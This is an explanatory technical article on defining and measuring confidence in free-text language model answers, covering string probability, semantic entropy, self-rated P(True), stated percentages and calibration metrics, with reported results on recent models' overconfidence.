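# Defining the prediction and its confidence for open-ended language model generation

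## Why a text generator has no ready-made prediction or confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its answer to a factual question usually reads well whether it is right or wrong. Researchers in confidence estimation, a branch of machine learning, try to assign such an answer a number, ideally the probability that it is correct.

An operator can use a confidence score to withhold every answer below a threshold, or to send those answers to a person for checking. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point to medicine and law, where operators need some signal that separates routine queries from likely failures. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares leading models by how well their stated confidence matches their results. These uses all require someone to have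 defined what the score measures confidence in. For free text, that takes several decisions, and published methods make them differently.

### From labels to strings

A classifier provides both a prediction and a confidence. It has a fixed list of labels, computes a raw score for each, and passes the scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials so that the results add up to 1. For a photograph, the result might be cat 0.8, dog 0.15, fox 0.05. The top label is the prediction and its probability is the confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) writes the output as a pair, (Ŷ, P̂), and defines P̂ as the probability that Ŷ is correct. The photograph has exactly one true label, so the prediction is correct if it matches that label.

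A language model is also a classifier, but its labels are the possible next tokens. Given a question x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a complete string s is the product of these steps:

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make a string with probability 0.36. Such probabilities are enough to define the prediction and its confidence for a multiple-choice question. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single token (A, B, C or D) then contains the whole answer. The prediction and its confidence are harder to define for free text.

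Take the question "What is the capital of France?" Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, imagine two sets of outputs:

| First case | Probability | Second case | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | Paris | 0.5 |
| Rome | 0.4 | It's Paris | 0.4 |
| London | 0.1 | London | 0.1 |

The string "Paris" has probability 0.5 in both cases. In the first case, the answer Paris also has probability 0.5, and the model is nearly evenly split between two cities. In the second case, the answer Paris has probability 0.9 because two strings express it. Strings that count as the same answer to a given question form a meaning class, and the sum of their probabilities is the semantic probability of that class. Length also affects a string's probability. Each extra token multiplies it by a factor of at most 1, so "The capital of France is Paris" tends to have a lower probability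 than "Paris", even though both give the same answer.

Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and any of them might be a way of saying Paris. But one can estimate it by drawing some answers from the model and counting how many mean Paris.

Longer texts raise a different problem because they can be partly true. A paragraph about a scientist's life may give the right birthplace and prize but the wrong university. *FActScore* (2023), a method for grading long texts piece by piece, reports that ChatGPT's output contains 4.4 pieces of information per sentence and that about 40% of sentences mix supported and unsupported ones. In its leading example, 66.7% of the facts in one text are supported and 10.0% in another, but a single verdict on the whole text would give both zero. Generating the paragraph several times does not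 solve the problem either, because the versions can differ in meaning without contradicting each other. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that when a sentence of a biography is regenerated, one version may describe the person's family and the next the person's profession.

### Five choices

Every method that turns generated text into a prediction with a confidence must specify the unit, the sampling distribution, the grouping rule, the score and the correctness label.

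The unit, meaning the thing that is right or wrong, can be an exact string, a meaning, a claim inside a longer text, or the whole text. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) show the problems with units that are too small or too large, using a matrix multiplication in which one entry should be 135. Grading each character gives partial credit to −130, which is wrong, while grading the whole matrix gives no credit for the correct entries if a single one is wrong. They use the single entry and the row as units instead.

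The answers available to the method depend on the sampling distribution. A program normally adjusts the token probabilities using a setting called temperature, T, and then picks each token at random according to the adjusted probabilities. To adjust them, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that Paris, Rome and London are single tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. At temperature 1, these stay the same. At temperature 0.5, they become roughly 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and at temperature 2, roughly 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. Greedy decoding, the limit as temperature goes to zero, always picks the most likely token, which here is Paris.

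Temperature affects any method that measures confidence by the agreement between samples. The share of "Paris" rises from 43% to 60% as the temperature drops from 2 to 0.5, although the model and the question are the same. Under greedy decoding, all samples agree on every question, so Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, warn that their sampling methods give degenerate results there. The graded answer also often comes from a different distribution than the samples. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers at temperature 1 to measure uncertainty, then grade a separate answer drawn at 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best attempt. *The First Token Knows* (2026) uses a greedy answer and ten samples at temperature 0.7.

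A grouping rule assigns each string to a meaning class. In the second case above, a rule that compares exact strings gives the top answer 0.5, and a rule that merges "Paris" with "It's Paris" gives it 0.9.

The score is a number that can be a string's probability, the share of samples in a meaning class, the model's own rating of its answer, or a measure of how similar the samples are. Not all of these are probabilities. One of the scores of Lin and colleagues can take values such as 10 or 0.4. These values can rank answers, but they can't be read as percentages until someone rescales them against answers of known correctness. The share of samples lies between 0 and 1, but it describes how the model's outputs vary under random decoding. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, stress that treating this share as a degree of belief in the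 answer requires a further assumption, which most of the literature makes without stating it.

Last, the correctness label records whether the answer counts as correct, and one tests the confidence against it. If the label requires an exact match with the reference "Paris", then "It's Paris" counts as an error. Kuhn and colleagues accept any answer whose word overlap with the reference passes a threshold. Lin and colleagues have GPT-3.5 grade each answer. Their human check put its accuracy at about 0.95, so about one label in twenty is wrong, however the confidence is computed.

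The choices differ widely across five published set-ups. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), for example, takes a protocol designed for multiple-choice questions and applies it to free text.

| Work | Unit scored | Answers drawn | Grouping rule | Score | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | A question | 10 samples | Two answers match if each implies the other | Entropy over meanings | Word overlap with the reference |
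| Lin and colleagues | A question or one answer | 20 samples | None; a degree of similarity for each pair | Average similarity to the samples | Grade from GPT-3.5 |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | The most frequent meaning | Several samples at temperature 1 | A language model extracts a short answer | Share of samples with that meaning | Same meaning class as the reference |
| *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* | One string | One greedy answer | None | String probability, adjusted for length | Exact match |
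| Amit and colleagues | An entry or line of a long output | One output | None | Token probabilities, combined | Exact match with a computed solution |

### Confidence in an answer, uncertainty about a question

Some of these scores depend on both the question x and a particular answer s, while others depend on the question alone. Lin and colleagues write these as C(x, s) and U(x), respectively. Here "confidence" means a number from 0 to 1 assigned to one prediction and interpreted as the probability that it is correct. An "uncertainty score" only has to rank questions or answers by how doubtful they are.

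The usual uncertainty score is entropy, which measures how widely probability spreads over the possible outcomes:

H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and 1.10 when three outcomes are equally likely. For Paris 0.5, Rome 0.4 and London 0.1, it is 0.35 + 0.37 + 0.23, or about 0.94. It stays the same whichever city the model prints, whereas the confidence is 0.5 if the model prints Paris and 0.1 if it prints London. If the strings with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 are instead two ways of saying Paris, the entropy over strings is still 0.94. Merging those two strings lowers it to 0.33, which Kuhn and colleagues call the semantic entropy.

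Many papers treat uncertainty and confidence as plain opposites. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) does so deliberately, because it scores the query and cannot list all the possible responses. A question-level score gives the same value to a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so it can't be used to tell them apart. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, answer-level scores were generally better for picking out good individual answers. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024) produces an answer-level score by training a simple statistical model to estimate the probability that a given response is correct.

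High uncertainty need not mean ignorance, either. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking, as of 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, since the game was played in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. A model that split evenly between the two would have an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though neither answer would be wrong.

### Measuring whether the number is any good

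Calibration and discrimination both matter in a confidence score, and a score can have either one without the other. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed share of correct predictions, so about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. It discriminates if it ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones.

The common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the predictions:

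ECE = Σ (bin size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If 100 answers all have confidence 0.7 and 60 are correct, the error is 0.1. The result depends on the bins, which the user has to choose, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes. Suppose 50 answers have confidence 0.9, another 50 have 0.5, and 35 in each group are correct. With all the answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the error is 0, but with a separate bin for each group the error is 0.2.

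The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. At confidence 0.7, a correct answer scores 0.09 and a wrong one scores 0.49.

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

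An operator can apply the same idea using rejection accuracy, which is the share of correct answers among the most confident X%. In one test by Lin and colleagues, keeping only the more confident half of a LLaMA model's answers to trivia questions raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%. AURAC is the area under the curve of these accuracies over all values of X. Unlike AUROC, it also rises with the model's overall accuracy.

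In an invented example of how the measures can disagree, a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and four methods score each answer. Methods C and D divide the answers into the same two halves, with 45 correct answers in the higher-scoring half and 15 in the lower.

| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy on the top 50% | AURAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.7 to every answer | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.60 |
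| B: 0.6 to every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.60 |
| C: 0.9 to the upper half, 0.3 to the lower | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 90% | 0.81 |
| D: 1.0 to the upper half, 0.8 to the lower | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 90% | 0.81 |

Method B is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Matta and colleagues centre their critique on this weakness of calibration. Method D has the worst calibration error of the four methods but ranks the answers exactly as well as Method C. An operator can use D as it is to drop the weaker half of the answers, but not to answer only when the chance of error is below 25%, because D assigns a confidence of 0.8 to answers that are right 30% of the time.

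Early work on free text mostly measured ranking because the Brier score seemed intractable. Kuhn et al. argued in 2023 that computing it would require summing the probabilities of every possible way of giving the correct answer. The exact sum is intractable, but Nakkiran et al. and Wang et al. have since estimated semantic probabilities from sample counts, which makes calibration measurable with some sampling error.

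How well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones can depend heavily on how confidence is defined. Matta and colleagues put 1,500 short factual questions to one open model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, and computed confidence in three ways. Agreement among 16 samples had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.596 for the probability the model gave to "true" when asked to verify its answer and 0.559 for a probability it stated in words. The last two scores were near certainty for both right and wrong answers, so an operator using either to decide when to abstain would have done only slightly better than chance.

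## Confidence in one given answer: string probability and self-rating

The two weakest scores in that comparison, the probability of "true" and the stated probability, have the practical advantage of applying to a single generated answer, as does the probability of the answer's own string. None of the three requires a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing, and in its basic form each requires at most one extra call to the model.

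### The probability of the string

In practice, programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, because a product of hundreds of factors below 1 soon becomes too small for a computer to store:

log p(s | x) = log p(s₁ | x) + log p(s₂ | s₁, x) + …

The sum ranks answers in the same order as the product. To offset the effect of length, many methods divide it by the number of tokens, N. Exponentiating the result gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

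length-normalised score = exp[(1/N) × log p(s | x)]

In an invented example, a model asked "What is the capital of France?" begins its answer with "Paris" 50% of the time and with "The" 40% of the time. The calculation leaves out the token that ends the answer.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Log | Log ÷ N | Length-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
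| The capital of France is Paris | 0.4, 0.9, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.9 | 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.20 | 0.82 |
| The capital of France is Rome | 0.4, 0.9, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.05 | 0.02 | −4.09 | −0.68 | 0.51 |

The product is lower for the full sentence than for the single word, mostly because of "The", whose probability reflects how the answer begins and not which city it names. Length normalisation raises the sentence's score to 0.82. But it also raises the wrong sentence's score to 0.51, just above the correct one-word answer, because five routine words dilute the effect of the city name.

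The product is the probability that the model, sampling at temperature 1, writes exactly this string, not the probability that the string is correct. The length-normalised score isn't the probability of any event. The three answers in the table are mutually exclusive outputs, so their probabilities can't sum to more than 1, but their normalised scores sum to 1.83. Some papers report the reciprocal of the normalised score, the perplexity, which *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) lists among the measures that need only one output.

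Kuhn and colleagues (2023) found "little theoretical justification" for length normalisation, despite its empirical success. They interpret it as assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on length, which they accept as roughly true in some settings. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short reference answers, they expect longer answers to be more uncertain, so dividing by length can discard useful information. In *LITCAB*, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) used the geometric mean as confidence for phrases and single sentences, assuming that each expresses one idea, but considered it unsuitable for whole paragraphs.

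### The case for the most likely string

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that the probability of the most likely string gives a principled measure of uncertainty without any length correction. Their argument starts from proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if reporting the true probabilities minimises the expected penalty.

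Most earlier work implicitly uses the logarithmic rule, whose penalty is −log of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If a model's output distribution is the forecast and its own samples are the outcomes, the expected penalty is the entropy over all strings, which one can only estimate by sampling. The zero-one rule has a penalty of 0 if the outcome is the forecast's most likely string, s\*, and 1 otherwise. Its expected penalty is

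1 − p(s\* | x)

This quantity depends on one string only. Taking −log p(s\* | x) instead preserves the ranking.

Searching every string for s\* is impossible, so Aichberger and colleagues score the greedy answer instead and call the score G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood. Greedy decoding can miss the most likely string. Suppose a model begins with "The" with probability 0.6 and then splits evenly between three sentences, while "Paris" alone has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding returns one of the three sentences, which has probability 0.2, and misses "Paris". In Aichberger and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step, ranked answers only slightly better than greedy decoding. Scoring a single random sample was clearly worse than either.

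They tested G-NLL on six open models, using trivia questions, questions from Google searches and elementary maths problems. Its average AUROC was 0.721, and it came first in 13 of 18 settings, ahead of measures that use ten samples, including semantic entropy. The average hides large differences between settings. Averaging their results over the six models gives:

| Answers | Correctness label | Mean AUROC of G-NLL |
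|---|---|---|
| Short phrases | Word overlap with the reference | 0.83 |
| Short phrases | Grade from Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 |
| Full sentences | Grade from Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 |

Only the label changes between the first two rows. The drop may arise because the word-overlap label and string probability both penalise extra words, so part of the 0.83 may reflect brevity. The grading model also makes mistakes, which would lower the second figure. For full sentences, where wording varies most, G-NLL was the best measure for only three of the six models.

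The theoretical argument also has limits. The zero-one rule is proper, but it penalizes a 51% forecast for Paris the same as a 99% forecast, so it does little to reward accurate probabilities. The outcomes in the calculation are the model's own outputs, so 1 − p(s\* | x) is the chance that another sample will differ from the most likely string. That chance can be low even when the string is false, because a model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it almost every time. Aichberger and colleagues' full derivation has a second term for uncertainty about the model itself, but they omit it because it is too hard to estimate.

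The argument also doesn't show that a string is the right unit. When "Paris" and "It's Paris" together make up 90% of the outputs, as in Kuhn and colleagues' second case, the measure still gives an uncertainty of 0.5. The top probability can also be lower because a question has several valid answers. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that G-NLL ignores meaning. They note that the same derivation works for the most likely meaning, but estimating that meaning's probability takes several samples, which removes the computational advantage.

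G-NLL also needs the probabilities of the generated tokens. Aichberger and colleagues expected most commercial interfaces to provide them, but Wang and colleagues report that these interfaces often do not.

### P(True)

A model can also judge its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a method called P(True), which in its fuller version works as follows:

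1. Sample five answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Write a new prompt containing the question, the five answers as "brainstormed ideas", and one of them as the possible answer.
3. Ask whether the possible answer is (A) true or (B) false.
4. Read off the probability that the model assigns to "(A)" as its next output.

The basic version of P(True) leaves out the list of samples. In the paper's example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each. The answer to judge is James Monroe. The list shows the model how its answers vary, so the fuller version of P(True) combines self-rating with agreement between samples.

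P(True) is the probability of a particular reply to a particular prompt, so we can read it as the probability that the answer is correct only if the model's true-or-false replies are calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration depended on whose answers the model was judging. Their largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on human-written answer options, except for some overconfidence at the extremes. When it judged its own answers without worked examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated, and P(True) was typically close to 50%. Adding 20 worked examples made P(True) reasonably well calibrated but helped less with separating right answers from wrong ones.

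Showing the five samples helped substantially on short answers and less on computer programs and written maths solutions. Smaller models' answers were also easier for models of every size to judge. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are hard to judge because they may lie close to the boundary between answers it accepts and those it rejects. Because the same model produced the answer, its judgement is not an independent check.

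### Stated percentages

Verbalised confidence is simpler still. The prompt asks for a number, usually from 0 to 100, and the model writes one. This works through any interface, because it needs no token probabilities. But the number is generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often the model would give that answer or how often such answers are right. It acts as a probability of correctness only where tests on graded answers confirm it. (Confidence expressed in prose, such as "I am fairly sure", raises further problems of interpretation.)

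The wording of the request also determines which probability the model should report. *Position* (2026), an essay on training language models for self-consistency, distinguishes a model's estimate that it will answer a question correctly from its estimate that one particular answer it has already produced is correct. The first should match the share of correct answers over repeated attempts.

Stated percentages are often coarse. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that four of six chat models gave only rounded percentages on a test of life-expectancy estimates. Many answers then share the same score, which limits how well the score can rank them.

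In 2023, work by Tian and colleagues suggested that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models with instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. More recent results from open models point the other way for P(True). Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They asked for confidence in each of the four options in turn. Averaging their results over the six models gives these calibration errors:

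| Version | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Instruction-tuned model in chat format | 0.29 | 0.61 |

Three of every four options are wrong, so a model that stated 90% for all of them would have an error of 0.65. The figures therefore mostly measure how poorly the models reject wrong answers, and they overstate the error on the answers a model chooses. The comparison between methods and versions still holds because all of them were tested on the same options.

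Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then changed only who appeared to have given the answer. Placing an option in the assistant's part of the conversation instead of the user's raised P(True) by an average of 16 percentage points and the stated percentage by 18. The answer itself was the same, so these scores depend on more than the question and the answer. Attributing the model's answer to the user reduced overconfidence without retraining. The experiment does not show whether the effect is as large for free-text answers.

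### Overconfidence in recent models

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct test on free text. They tested five commercial models on three question sets: SimpleQA, which has short factual questions; Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert-level questions; and PopQA, which asks about lesser-known people and things. Each cell gives the accuracy, followed by the calibration error of the stated percentage.

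| Model | SimpleQA | HLE | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34%; 0.52 | 10%; 0.68 | 40%; 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48%; 0.20 | 21%; 0.46 | 51%; 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61%; 0.38 | 15%; 0.79 | 51%; 0.46 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23%; 0.61 | 7%; 0.73 | 41%; 0.43 |
| Mistral Large | 26%; 0.60 | 5%; 0.81 | 39%; 0.47 |

Wang and colleagues averaged the stated percentage over 50 answers per question, so the score describes the question more than any one answer. They also counted a missing or unreadable percentage as 100%, which can inflate the error.

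Calibration error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but accuracy limits how much of it can come from underconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 21% of the HLE questions correctly, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.21 of its 0.46 error, and at least 0.25 must come from overconfidence. However, *ConfidenceBench* found the same model underconfident on all four types of multiple-choice question it tested. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score on that benchmark, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

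Question difficulty explains much of this variation. In a preregistered study of 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, but most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. This pattern arises if confidence falls too little as questions get harder.

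Michael and colleagues had models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and minimum age, and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. This let them vary difficulty without changing the topic. They took the true probabilities from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models stated 34% on average, when the true figure was about 10%. Over the whole test, models marketed as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for chat models.

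Some of the largest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy come from forecasting. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used questions from prediction markets and reports that GPT-5.2 was right 34% of the time when it stated a confidence of 90% or more. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 70% of the time, but on only 20 predictions. The GPT-5.2 figure needs caution because it implies a 66% error rate, while the paper also reports that models were wrong only 15–32% of the time at this confidence level.

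For models released since then, the results depend heavily on the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents, three times each. When only the relevant documents were available, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were correct. When Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence, its average confidence was 94.5%, and 94.8% of those answers were correct. When the relevant documents were buried among irrelevant ones, average confidence in answers rated at least 90% exceeded accuracy by 17 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 for Claude Fable 5.

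The grading rule in that study rejected some correct answers, such as "$8.4M" where the reference was "$8.4 million". A more permissive rule changed 46 of roughly 1,470 grades across the six models from wrong to right. In a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 80% fell from 72% to about 50%. The size of the overconfidence is therefore uncertain.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested a different task, telling AI-generated portraits from real ones. It found a gap of only 0.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. The task offers two options and no free-text answer, so this result does not overturn the one on financial documents, but it rules out applying one fixed correction to every confidence GPT-5.6 Sol states. An operator has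 to check the percentages on the kind of question the system will face.

### Training a predictor of correctness

One can also train a predictor on graded answers instead of asking for a number. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and graded them. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know". They added an output to the model and trained the whole network to predict these labels.

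P(IK) estimates the share of a model's answers to a question, sampled at temperature 1, that would be correct. It is a question-level score because it doesn't require a proposed answer. It can be high even when the model has no real knowledge. For example, if the question asks for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right about three-quarters of the time.

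The predictor worked well on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its calibration did not transfer reliably to other tasks. Kadavath and colleagues compared a version trained only on trivia with one trained on several tasks, including the two shown here. In the second task, the model completes a story.

| Test task | Trivia training only: AUROC; Brier score | Training on several tasks: AUROC; Brier score |
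|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.928; 0.194 | 0.987; 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606; 0.431 | 0.853; 0.108 |

When trained only on trivia, the predictor ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score was not far below the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. On story completion it did much worse than that baseline because it gave low probabilities to almost everything.

Liu and colleagues trained a score for individual answers instead. Their method, LitCab, adds a single layer that adjusts the model's token probabilities and has less than 2% as many parameters as the original model. Training raises the length-normalised score of correct answers and lowers that of incorrect ones. On Llama 2 7B, LitCab reduced the average calibration error by up to 30%.

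The training objective does not guarantee calibration. For each pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, the loss is 1 plus the incorrect answer's score minus the correct one's. It therefore always falls as the incorrect answer's score moves towards 0 and the correct one's towards 1, even when the evidence supports scores in between. Anyone applying the method to another model or task would have to measure its calibration again.

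## Deciding when two answers mean the same

Any score based on agreement between samples depends on the rule for grouping answers by meaning, and a poor rule can change both the model's apparent answer and its confidence.

### Exact match and majority vote

The simplest rule compares final answers character by character. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues used it in self-consistency, a method they introduced in 2022 for problems that a model solves by writing out its reasoning. A program samples several solutions, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most frequent one. If five solutions to an arithmetic problem end in 72, 72, 24, 72 and 96, the program returns 72. That answer's share of the samples, 0.6, can serve as its confidence.

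Exact match suits arithmetic because a number can be written in only a few ways, and a program can remove most of the differences between them. For maths problems, Nakkiran and colleagues extract the final number or formula by pattern matching, standardise spacing and notation, and compare the results directly.

The rule breaks down on ordinary sentences. Suppose a model gives these ten answers to "What is the capital of France?":

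| Answer | Samples |
|---|---|
| Rome | 4 |
| Paris | 3 |
| It's Paris | 2 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 1 |

Exact match returns Rome, the wrong answer, with a confidence of 0.4, because it splits the votes for Paris between three wordings. Grouping by meaning combines those votes and returns Paris with a confidence of 0.6.

Counting shared words instead of requiring identical strings is still an unreliable way to tell whether two answers mean the same. "Paris is the capital of France" shares five of its six words with "Berlin is the capital of France", a different answer, but fewer with "France's capital is Paris", which means the same. Kuhn and colleagues use these sentences to distinguish similarity of form from sameness of meaning.

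### Meaning classes

To turn samples into probabilities, a grouping rule has to put each answer in exactly one class. Kuhn and colleagues describe the ideal rule as an equivalence relation E(s, s′), which holds when answers s and s′ mean the same. An equivalence relation has three properties:

- It is reflexive: every answer means the same as itself.
- It is symmetric: if s means the same as s′, then s′ means the same as s.
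- It is transitive: if s means the same as s′, and s′ means the same as s″, then s means the same as s″.

Any relation with these properties divides the possible answers into classes that don't overlap and together include every answer, so the class probabilities add up to 1, as a classifier's label probabilities do. Without transitivity, an answer could match two classes that don't match each other, and there would be no unique way to divide up the probability.

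Whether two answers mean the same also depends on the question, because an answer like "Paris" is not a statement on its own. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris", but as a reply to "Where did they sign the treaty?", it means that they signed the treaty in Paris.

### Testing entailment in both directions

Kuhn and colleagues turned this definition into a procedure using entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Under their rule, called bidirectional entailment, two answers mean the same only if each entails the other. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but the reverse does not hold, so the two statements differ in meaning.

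They test this with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a model that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Theirs is DeBERTa-large, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The procedure works as follows:

1. Put the first sampled answer in a class of its own.
2. Take the next answer and pair it with the first member of an existing class, writing the question in front of both.
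3. Run the classifier to test whether the class member entails the new answer, and run it again with the two swapped.
4. If both results are "entailment", add the new answer to the class. Otherwise, try the next class.
5. If no class fits, open a new one. Then return to step 2 until every answer has a class.

Comparing each answer with only one member of a class reduces the number of comparisons. Ten answers require 9 if they all mean the same and 45 if they all differ. In practice, Kuhn and colleagues found few classes. On TriviaQA, ten samples formed 1.9 classes on average when the model's answer was correct and 3.9 when it was wrong. On CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage, the averages were 1.3 and 1.8. They also report that one comparison takes much less time than generating one token with the main model.

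The computation needed to compare answers matters more with larger samples. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) drew 100 answers per question to obtain reference values, which can require up to 4,950 comparisons for each question. This was one reason they used only a fifth of the questions in their largest dataset.

To check the procedure, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples from each dataset by hand. The classifier's decisions matched the labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. (An appendix gives 95.3% for CoQA.)

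Even at these accuracies, a question that requires many comparisons can involve several errors. At an error rate of 7.3%, 45 comparisons would produce about three errors on average. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the errors split paraphrases, which makes the model look less certain than it is, or merge different answers, which makes it look more certain. Because most CoQA answers fell into one or two classes, a rule that merged every pair would probably have scored well there too.

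*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a review that used the same kind of classifier on newer models, identifies splitting as a particular problem on TriviaQA. It attributes this to very short answers, for which similar wording is not a reliable sign of the same meaning. When the classifier misses an entailment, it splits one meaning across several classes, which makes the entropy too high.

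The classifier also depends on the answers being intelligible. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. In a hand check of 100 of the classifier's decisions at that temperature, only 61% were correct.

### When the order of the samples matters

Having the same meaning is transitive, but a classifier's decisions need not be. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. Small differences can then add up along a chain of answers.

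Suppose a model answers "How tall is the tower?" ten times: "about 300 metres" four times, "about 310 metres" twice and "about 320 metres" four times. Suppose also that the classifier treats answers 10 metres apart as equivalent but not answers 20 metres apart. The procedure compares new answers only with the first member of each class, starting with the oldest class. The result depends on which answer comes first:

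| First answer | Classes | Share of the largest class | Entropy over the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 300 metres | 300 and 310; 320 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| About 310 metres | 300, 310 and 320 | 1.0 | 0 |
| About 320 metres | 310 and 320; 300 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

The same ten answers can give a confidence of 0.6 or 1.0, depending on how we group them. Even when the confidence is 0.6, the winning class may centre on 300 metres or on 320 metres.

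Testing every pair can remove the effect of order. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that process images and text, links every pair that passes the test in both directions and treats each connected group as a class. For the tower, this always gives a single class because 310 links 300 to 320, even though the classifier labeled 300 and 320 as different. The method also requires all 45 comparisons for every question with ten samples.

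*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which measures the diversity of claims in model output, adds a claim to a class if it matches any one member. To save time, it tests each claim only against the claims most similar to it, and it breaks up large classes afterwards. Before that last step, the classes still depend on the order of the claims. The tower answers form one class in the order 300, 310, 320, but two in the order 300, 320, 310.

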